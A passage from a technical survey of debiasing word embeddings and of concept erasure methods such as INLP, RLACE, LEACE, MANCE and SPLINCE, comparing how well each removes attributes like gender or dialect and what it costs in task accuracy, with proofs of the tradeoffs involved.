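| Flattening, then removal (Du and Joseph) | Nonlinear classifier: 99% → 51.8% | Word similarity: 56.2 → 60.2; sentiment of film reviews: 80.9% → 68.5% |

Clustering is a weak test of whether a method has removed gender information. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied their procedure, the two clusters had almost no relation to gender, yet the neural network still recovered the labels 85% of the time. Double-hard debiasing's low clustering score is therefore poor evidence that it removed the information, particularly since Wang and colleagues used the same kind of clustering to choose which direction to delete.

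Ravfogel and colleagues report that a nonlinear support vector machine did no better than chance on their debiased vectors. Iskander and colleagues applied the same removal method to GloVe and found that the same type of classifier reached 94.4%, so one classifier's failure does not show that the labels are unrecoverable. The improvement in similarity scores also did not recur in their tests, where the method slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.400 to 0.389.

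Du and Joseph's vectors came closest to full removal by these tests, but they also showed the largest loss. Accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell by more than twelve percentage points on one dataset, though it stayed similar on another dataset of short reviews. Word similarity scores improved, so this serious damage would not have shown up on a similarity benchmark alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of flattening the space from that of deleting gender, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing gender.

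Some biases involve combinations of groups. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, give the example of "hair weaves", which stereotypes link to African American women but not to African Americans or women in general. Because treating gender and race separately may miss this association, they look for a direction close to both the gender and race subspaces and remove it.

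### Whether a lower bias score makes applications fairer

People who debias an embedding usually want to change what a program does with it. Researchers often test this with coreference resolution, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias dataset contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", each with a counterpart that uses the opposite pronoun. A program's bias is the difference between its scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that do not.

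Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared such gaps with WEAT, the association test described earlier. They made embeddings more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text, or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained coreference models in English and hate speech detectors in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable relationship between the two measures. Coreference with word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but coreference with fastText, an embedding method that also uses fragments of words, showed none.

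Part of the problem was that WEAT and WinoBias tested different associations. Two of the three English WEAT tests compared mathematics or science with the arts, and the third compared career with family, whereas WinoBias concerns specific occupations. Katô and Miyao repeated the comparison in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), using word lists taken from the application's own data. Across 45 embeddings, WEAT correlated with the coreference gap at 0.83 to 0.91. With the standard word lists, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative.

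For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped, and most correlations stayed close to zero. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, whereas WinoBias directly tests which occupation a program links to a pronoun. Even for coreference, a gap of about 0.1 in F-score remained when the WEAT score was zero. The high correlation was also measured on embeddings that the researchers had altered using expanded versions of the same word lists, so it may not carry over to other debiasing methods.

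Debiasing can make a program much less biased on coreference while its embedding still contains recoverable gender information. In tests by Wang and colleagues, hard debiasing cut the gap on the harder WinoBias sentences from 29.0 to 19.7 points, and double-hard debiasing cut it to 7.7. The double-hard method lowered the score on ordinary coreference only from 66.5 to 66.4. For coreference, these results contradict Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who left hard debiasing out of their experiments, expecting it to change WEAT scores without changing applications.

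Removing more of that information does not necessarily help. Du and Joseph's full procedure reduced their coreference gap from 20.5 to 13.9 points, about the same as hard debiasing, which reached 14.4. When they skipped the flattening step, clustering accuracy fell almost to chance, but the gap was 18.4 points, larger than with hard debiasing.

In another application, hard debiasing worsened gender bias. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained networks to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography. For each occupation, they measured the difference between the shares of women and men whom the network classified correctly, then averaged these differences. They also trained a second classifier to predict the person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

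| Embedding | Accuracy on occupations | Average gap between women and men | Accuracy at recovering gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Hard debiasing with no exempt words | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Prost and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the exempt words. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components act as noise that masks the signal from "he" and "she". Hard debiasing removes this noise, which makes the signal easier to detect. When they neutralised every word and equalised the pairs, the gap shrank with almost no loss of accuracy.

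That version gives "he" and "she" the same vector, which does little harm when the task is to recognise a dentist but would matter more in tasks that depend on gendered meanings. Wang and colleagues found that neutralising every word reduced accuracy on analogies about meaning from 80.5% to 78.6%, whereas hard debiasing with the usual exemptions left it at 80.3%. The exemptions preserve some useful knowledge, but an application can use the exempted words to infer gender.

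Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender more thoroughly, running 150 rounds of their procedure with fastText vectors on a similar set of biographies. A summary measure of the gap between women and men fell by about half, from 0.184 to 0.089, while accuracy in predicting occupations fell from 78.1% to 73.0%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies.

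## Concept erasure and what it does to a model's other abilities

Concept erasure starts from labelled examples instead of hand-picked word pairs. Each representation has a label for the concept to remove, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. An algorithm then looks for a way to transform the representations so that a classifier can no longer predict the labels. The methods below edit only the representations, not the network's weights. Researchers developed most of them on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT is tiny by current standards, so its exact scores matter less than the differences between methods.

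### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the probe's direction, stopping when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. With a two-valued label, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional representations of the biographies. The gap between women and men fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy on occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With plain word counts as the input, though, 100 rounds raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%. Iskander and colleagues note that every projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds shrink them towards zero.

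INLP needs many rounds partly because the direction an accurate probe uses is often the wrong one to delete. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, (z + n, n), where z is 1 for women and −1 for men, and n is a useful quantity unrelated to gender. A least-squares probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives z exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves (n + z/2, n + z/2), which still contains gender. The next probe has the direction (1, 1), and deleting it leaves (0, 0), so the two rounds remove both gender and n. Deleting only the first number would have left (0, n), which removes gender and keeps n intact.

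### The adversarial version

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched directly for the deletion that does most harm to linear predictors of the concept. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a predictor with weights θ and a projection P that may delete at most k directions. The predictor minimises the total error and the projection maximises it:

min over θ, max over P of Σ loss(yᵢ, θ · Pxᵢ)

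Here yᵢ is the label of the representation xᵢ. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore also allows averages of projections, and updates each player in turn by a small step. For a least-squares predictor, the game's exact solution is to delete the direction in which the representation covaries with the label. In the example above, that direction is (1, 0), so deleting it preserves n.

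The choice of direction mattered a lot for BERT's representations of the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Directions deleted | Linear probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupations | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| 1, by INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| 100, by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
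| 1, by RLACE | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Most of INLP's seven-point loss was therefore unnecessary for this kind of erasure. Removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop linear probes from detecting gender, which changes the interpretation of INLP's many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded from them in 2020 that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. The damage from INLP also depended on the network. When the researchers first trained BERT itself to recognise occupations, deleting 100 directions with INLP lowered accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

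Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used an even simpler method, deleting the direction between the two classes' mean vectors. On word embeddings, this single deletion protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on WEAT, the word association test.

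### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean representation. This condition is called linear guardedness.

If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so equal means give the same average output for every class. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output, so always guessing that output does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, a small change in the weights, starting from the best constant guess, can use the difference to lower the cross-entropy. The means are equal exactly when every number in the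 representation has zero covariance with the label.

"Better" here means lower average loss, and accuracy can still exceed chance. Suppose three women have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three men have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other.

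Many transformations equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the representations. The matrix W "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses this. P is the projection onto the directions in which the whitened class means differ. If there are only two classes, δ is the difference between their means and Σ is the (invertible) covariance matrix of the representations, the formula becomes

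r(x) = x − [δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction measures how much of the concept is in x, using the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE then subtracts that fraction of δ from x, instead of subtracting along the probe's direction. In the example, with equal numbers of women and men, δ is (2, 0) and the fraction is z/2, so LEACE subtracts (z, 0) and leaves (n, n), which removes gender and keeps both copies of n.

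"Least" means the smallest average squared distance between the old and new representations, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. The same formula is optimal for every distance defined by an inner product, including those that weight some directions more heavily. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that deleting a concept's direction from a model's activations, a common form of steering, is a special case of LEACE for standardised data. Even a small change to the representations can cause a large loss of ability if later layers depend on what LEACE removes.

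On the biographies, LEACE lowered occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. Even when men and women have equal means over all biographies, their means can differ among nurses, so a classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently.

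### What nonlinear predictors can still recover

Suppose women's representations lie at −2 and 2 along some direction and men's lie at −1 and 1. Both means are zero, so the representation is linearly guarded, but squaring the number separates the classes perfectly. A small neural network can learn to do this, and so can the later layers of a model with edited representations. After RLACE removed gender from GloVe vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender labels with over 90% accuracy.

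Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking all nonlinear predictors without damage requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Practical methods therefore aim to block the predictors that people are likely to train.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the classes' whole distributions instead of only their means. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes the two classes overlap as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

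MMD² = (average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the classes)

The similarity of x and x′ is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With unlimited data, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD adjusts the projection step by step to reduce the discrepancy, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A two-stage version applies a form of LEACE first, which lets the user keep more dimensions for the same amount of erasure.

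Saillenfest and Lemberger compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a neural network to transform the representations. They used the biographies and tweets labelled by sentiment (happy or sad) and dialect (African American or Standard American English). Guessing would score 53.5% on gender and 50% on dialect.

| Method | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy | Dialect recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
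|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD, two-stage | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

For gender, LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions and still lost 14.5 points on occupations. It balanced removing gender against predicting occupations much better than the alternatives did, but lost far more points than linear erasure. Keeping 350 dimensions gave 72.7% on occupations, with a gap between women and men of 0.104 instead of 0.156. For dialect, the older methods did better on both measures. LEOPARD can only delete whole directions, so it had to discard all but 15 dimensions. Removing dialect harmed the main task much less than removing gender did, probably because the tweets contained equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment, whereas gender and occupation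 are correlated in the biographies.

### Editing along the natural data

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) attribute some of this damage to edits that move representations to where no real input would put them. They assume that natural representations lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. MANCE is meant to remove the concept while keeping representations on that surface.

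1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute for each representation the direction in which a small change would affect the prediction most.
2. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along these, giving more weight to those with more variation.
3. Reduce the representation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.
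4. Repeat, retraining the network every eight rounds so that it finds whatever remains.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another projection that reduces differences in how the two classes spread around their means. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters, erasing gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They measured damage on a related "control" task, such as predicting occupation when erasing gender. The table gives the average leakage, which is how much more accurate a newly trained nonlinear probe was than always guessing the most common class, when a method could lower the control-task score by at most three points.

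| Method | Leakage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 |
| INLP | 13.8 |
| Repeated nonlinear removal (Iskander and colleagues) | 9.4 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 9.8 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 |

Obliviator is the nonlinear method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. The averages exclude cases where a method exceeded the three-point limit. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, compared with 30 without the manifold constraint, so the constraint seems to reduce the damage.

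The damage to other abilities varied by concept. Linear methods were already enough for sycophancy. For gender, MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in only 3 of the 13 models when it was allowed to lose at most one point on occupations, but in 12 when it was allowed to lose five. It also worked less well on photographs of faces when the control attributes were closely correlated with the target, as lipstick is with being female.

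The true leakage is probably higher than the zero in the table. The probe was a small network trained on 7,200 examples, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 biographies for training, and more data might reveal more leakage. Avitan and colleagues also seem to have chosen each method's stopping point by its score on the test data. They measured damage only with probes for the chosen control concepts, so they did not test whether a language model would still write well with the edited representations.

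### What erasure does to language modelling

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured how much BERT relied on properties such as part of speech by deleting them from its representations and checking how much worse it became at predicting words. How easily a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much BERT relied on it.

How much erasure harms a model's other abilities depends on how much else the method removes. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, yet a linear probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The damage from INLP at layer 6 may therefore come more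 from losing hundreds of dimensions than from losing information about part of speech.

They then used LEACE to erase part of speech from the input to every layer of language models from 2023. They fitted the erasers in layer order, so that each one accounted for the changes made by earlier ones. The table gives the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier linear method that ignores correlations between features.

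| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

This loss is severe enough that Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor using only token frequencies, which would need 2.66 bits on Pythia's text. Deleting equally many random directions did almost nothing, which rules out the number of deleted dimensions as the cause. Part of speech is very useful for predicting the next word, and even the smallest edit that removes it makes predictions much worse. SAL gave higher figures, so testing it alone would have overstated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may also damage other information, so its figures are not a pure measure of that importance either.

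Part of speech is an extreme case that few people would want to remove. Stereotypes are a more realistic target, but the early evidence on them was hard to interpret. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*, compared five methods, including INLP, on models such as BERT and GPT-2. Improvements on bias benchmarks often came with worse language modelling, so it was hard to tell whether a method had reduced bias or just made the model worse.

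### When erasure improves performance

Removing information helps when that information interferes with the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) studies document embeddings, which people use to search and to group texts by topic. These embeddings encode a document's language and source as well as its content, so two German court rulings on different matters can be closer together than the German and French versions of the same ruling.

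Suppose, for example, that the dot product of two documents is the sum of a content term and a language term. The content term is 1 if the documents are about the same case and 0 otherwise, and the language term is 1 if they are in the same language and −1 otherwise. Compared with a German ruling, its French translation scores 1 − 1 = 0, and an unrelated German ruling scores 0 + 1 = 1. Erasing the language term reverses their order, because the translation then scores 1 and the unrelated ruling scores 0.

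Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase source or language from ten embedding models, with large gains on most tasks:

| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group bills and newspaper articles by topic (purity of the groups) | GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Match LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries of US Supreme Court cases (first result correct) | E5-base | 18.8% | 34.1% |
| Match German and French summaries of Swiss court cases (first result correct) | E5-base | 17.8% | 74.8% |
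| Match German and Italian summaries of Swiss court cases (first result correct) | E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |

They also looked for hidden damage by testing erasers fitted to the political and legal texts on unrelated benchmarks for search and sentence similarity. Scores for the two models they tested stayed about the same. Deleting the main directions of variation, chosen without labels, lowered the scores much more.

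Erasure helped most when a single direction explained much of the variation among the documents. That direction often corresponded to the source or language, as it did almost perfectly for the German and French court summaries. Erasing the source did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles. Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which erasing language had mixed results for multilingual search.

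### Whether erasure removes the right thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe may learn features that merely correlate with the concept. For example, a gender probe trained on biographies could rely on words about nursing, and deleting its direction would then remove information about occupations. According to Belrose and colleagues, Kumar, Tan and Sharma also found that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of a representation that are orthogonal to the concept.

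Part of this objection does not apply to LEACE, which trains no probe and, in the two-number example, preserves n, which INLP destroys. But if most nurses in the data are women, the mean representation of women's biographies will lie further towards nursing than the mean for men's. Equalising the means then removes some information about occupation too, and gender labels alone are not enough to separate gender from occupation.

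Several methods therefore also use labels for the useful task. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP probe on biographies from a single occupation, so that differences between occupations could not help it predict gender. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) splits representations into components, estimates how much each one matters for predicting gender and for predicting occupation, and deletes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. Task-conditional erasure, described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, removes the concept separately within each category of the task.

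Even with these precautions, erasure can reduce accuracy. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed dialect information from a classifier that labelled tweets as happy or sad, they also trained their probes within one category at a time. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Part of that drop was intended, because the original classifier probably relied partly on dialect. But 67% is also well below the 75% reached after erasure on the balanced data, which suggests that INLP removed information about sentiment along with dialect.

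## What erasure must cost when the attribute and the task are correlated

In the tweet experiment above, erasing dialect did little harm when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and much more when they were correlated. Better methods can reduce this harm, but part of it comes from the correlation itself.

Let W be the useful label and Z the unwanted attribute, each equal to 0 or 1. The strength of their correlation is

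b = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

This example uses 1,000 invented tweets with the same 80–20 mix as that experiment. W is 1 for happy tweets, and Z is 1 for tweets in African American English.

| | Happy (W = 1) | Sad (W = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| African American English (Z = 1) | 400 | 100 |
| Standard American English (Z = 0) | 100 | 400 |

Here b = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

### What the task label gives away

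If you know that one of these tweets is happy, you can guess that it is in African American English and be right 80% of the time. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) calls this the fundamental leakage of the task, because a representation that reveals the task label W must also reveal whatever W reveals about the attribute Z. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (Haijun He et al.) distinguishes it from conditional leakage, which is what the representation reveals about Z among examples with the same W.

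They measure both with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with Z = 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen example with Z = 0, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the score is W itself, the tweet in African American English is happy and the other is sad in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of such pairs. In another 32%, both have the same sentiment, so they tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. In general it is 1/2 + |b|/2.

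If a representation adds no information about Z beyond what W provides, no score computed from it can exceed this value. A lower score is only weak evidence that the representation adds nothing, because an attacker may rank examples badly overall and still distinguish values of Z among examples with the same W.

Stadler and colleagues also prove that no useful representation can hide everything except W. A representation that improves the best guess of W by some factor also improves the best guess of some other attribute by at least that factor, even for someone who already knows W. The proof assumes that every label is possible for every input, as when labels are noisy. The leaked attribute could be any property of the input, so the theorem does not rule out hiding a particular one, such as dialect.

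### Why equal averages conflict with a useful score

Take any linear score, such as the one that a linear probe computes. Suppose that its average reveals nothing about dialect beyond sentiment, so that it averages g₁ for happy tweets and g₀ for sad ones in both dialects. Its average over each dialect is then

g₀ + P(W = 1 | Z = 1) (g₁ − g₀) for Z = 1

g₀ + P(W = 1 | Z = 0) (g₁ − g₀) for Z = 0

Subtracting gives

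difference between the Z groups = b (g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness, the condition that LEACE enforces, makes this difference zero for every linear score. If b is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score no longer separates happy tweets from sad ones on average. A guarded representation must therefore either lose its linear signal for W or differ between the Z groups among examples with the same W.

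The tweets illustrate the second outcome. Suppose a score averages 1 for happy tweets and 0 for sad ones, and the representation encodes dialect separately. An eraser can then keep the gap of 1 between happy and sad tweets within each dialect, but only by lowering the score of every tweet in African American English by 0.6.

| Tweets | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, African American English | 1 | 0.4 |
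| Sad, African American English | 0 | −0.6 |
| Happy, Standard American English | 1 | 1 |
| Sad, Standard American English | 0 | 0 |
| All African American English | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All Standard American English | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two dialects now have the same average score overall, but happy tweets score differently by dialect, which they did not before. Erasure also makes happy and sad tweets harder to tell apart. If we pair a random happy tweet with a random sad one, 64% of pairs have the happy tweet in African American English and the sad one in Standard American English. In those pairs, the average gap between the happy and sad scores shrinks from 1 to 0.4. The gap grows to 1.6 when the dialects are reversed, but that happens in only 4% of pairs. If the scores for each combination of dialect and sentiment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC for sentiment falls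 from 0.92 to 0.79.

He and colleagues extend the proof to nonlinear scores when erasure is complete, meaning that the representation is statistically independent of Z. The same subtraction then works for the average of any function of the score. If a score gives no information about Z beyond what W gives, it must have the same distribution for both values of W, so it is useless for the task.

### The errors that equal treatment forces

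If a representation is independent of Z, any predictor that uses only that representation gives positive answers at the same rate in both groups, which is called demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that such a predictor's error rates in the two groups add up to at least |b|.

Suppose the predictor labels the same share r of tweets in each dialect as happy. In African American English, 80% of the tweets are happy, so at least |0.8 − r| of the labels are wrong. In Standard American English, 20% are happy, so at least |0.2 − r| are wrong. These two error rates sum to at least 0.6 for every r, so at least one dialect must have an error rate of 30% or more.

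Since the dialects are equally common here, a predictor with exact parity cannot exceed 70% accuracy, even with perfect information about each tweet. It could reach that limit by labelling every tweet in African American English correctly and calling 80% of the others happy. In the earlier experiment with correlated tweets, accuracy after INLP was 67%. If the test tweets had the mix assumed here, a method with exact parity could have been at most three points more accurate.

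Relaxing parity lowers the minimum for the summed error rates. If the two groups' positive rates may differ by 0.2, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.4. Other definitions of fairness avoid the conflict. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity, which requires only equal error rates in both groups, so a perfect predictor satisfies it.

### Erasing within each task label

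Task-conditional LEACE, which He and colleagues introduced, leaves alone what W reveals about Z. To see what it changes, split the covariance between the representation x and the attribute Z into parts:

Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of examples with W = 1. Among examples with W = w, the vector c_w is the covariance between x and Z, μ_w is the mean representation and ρ_w is the share with Z = 1. The last term points along the difference between the W groups, so it is part of the task signal. LEACE deletes the direction of the whole sum, whereas the task-conditional version deletes only c₀ and c₁:

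1. Separate the labelled examples by W and calculate c₀ and c₁.
2. Whiten the representations, project out these two directions and reverse the whitening, just as LEACE does with one direction.
3. Apply the resulting map to every new representation, which requires no labels.

On the data used for fitting, the Z groups then have equal means within each value of W. Their overall means still differ by b times the difference between the W groups.

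He and colleagues tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so b is 0.77, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest X-rays.

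| What a classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (linear probe) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (small neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

For the linear probe, changing the target of erasure cut the loss from 0.176 to 0.042, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed about the same. The additional damage from LEACE came only from hiding information that can be inferred from the diagnosis anyway. With the other two vision models, the loss fell from about 0.17 to about 0.04.

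LEACE also caused the kind of shift seen in the tweets. Before erasure, the linear probe detected collapsed lungs more easily in images with a tube, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, it detected them more easily in images without one. Task-conditional LEACE kept some of the shortcut, but it also did better than LEACE on images without tubes (0.854 against 0.808), so the shortcut does not explain the whole improvement.

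After LEACE, the tube was still detectable at 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor could easily miss this leakage by testing the representation alone. That attack reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis, which suggests that the representation reveals nothing extra. Task-conditional LEACE does not prevent the leakage either, because it guards only against linear predictors. Even that protection was imperfect on new patients, since only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate c₀ well.

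The other experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". It covered 85 pairs of attributes, with |b| from 0 to 0.68, and four vision models. After LEACE, the average AUROC for Z among photographs with the same W was between 0.86 and 0.90, so LEACE left 92–97% of the original advantage over guessing. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear classifier that was also given W reached an AUROC of only 0.58.

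Task-conditional LEACE helped mainly when the correlation was strong. In the most correlated third of the pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss LEACE caused in comparing photographs with different values of Z. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE in the least correlated third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the significance test the researchers had chosen in advance. But they could predict the loss from LEACE quite accurately before erasing anything, using a bell-curve calculation like the one for the tweets (R² of 0.92 to 0.96).

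Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, had already applied LEACE separately within each task label while training the network that produces the representations. They refitted the projections every five passes through the data. With smiling as the task and sex as the attribute, a nonlinear attacker identified sex correctly 54.8% of the time, less than the 58.0% possible from the task label alone. That comparison does not rule out leakage among people with the same label, as the X-rays show.

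### Keeping the task signal with SPLINCE

Linear guardedness determines which direction an eraser must delete, but it allows more than one result. In the earlier two-number example, (z + n, n), deleting the first number leaves (0, n), while LEACE leaves (n, n). A newly trained linear classifier can use n equally well in both cases, but an existing classifier that uses only the first number works on (n, n) and fails on (0, n).

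*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is then retrained without a penalty on large weights. The choice of projection matters when there is such a penalty, or when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model.

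Their method, SPLINCE, uses this freedom to protect the task. For representations with mean zero, it finds the matrix P that changes them least while satisfying

P Cov(x, Z) = 0 and P Cov(x, W) = Cov(x, W)

The equation for Z gives linear guardedness, and the equation for W preserves the linear task signal. No solution exists if the two covariances point along the same line. The incompatibility theorem also applies to SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE keeps the signal for W, it must leave some linear information about Z within at least one value of W whenever b is not zero.

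Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the last layer of Llama language models, using prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how stereotypically male it is and another for how male it is by definition; "waitress" has a low score on the second. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

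| Model and score | Unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, definition | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, definition | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's effect, and SPLINCE kept more of the effect of definitions. On Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE made the effect of definitions much stronger than it was originally, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour. The researchers add that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. On the X-rays, where the linear classifiers were retrained, SPLINCE's results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009, much as the theorem predicts.

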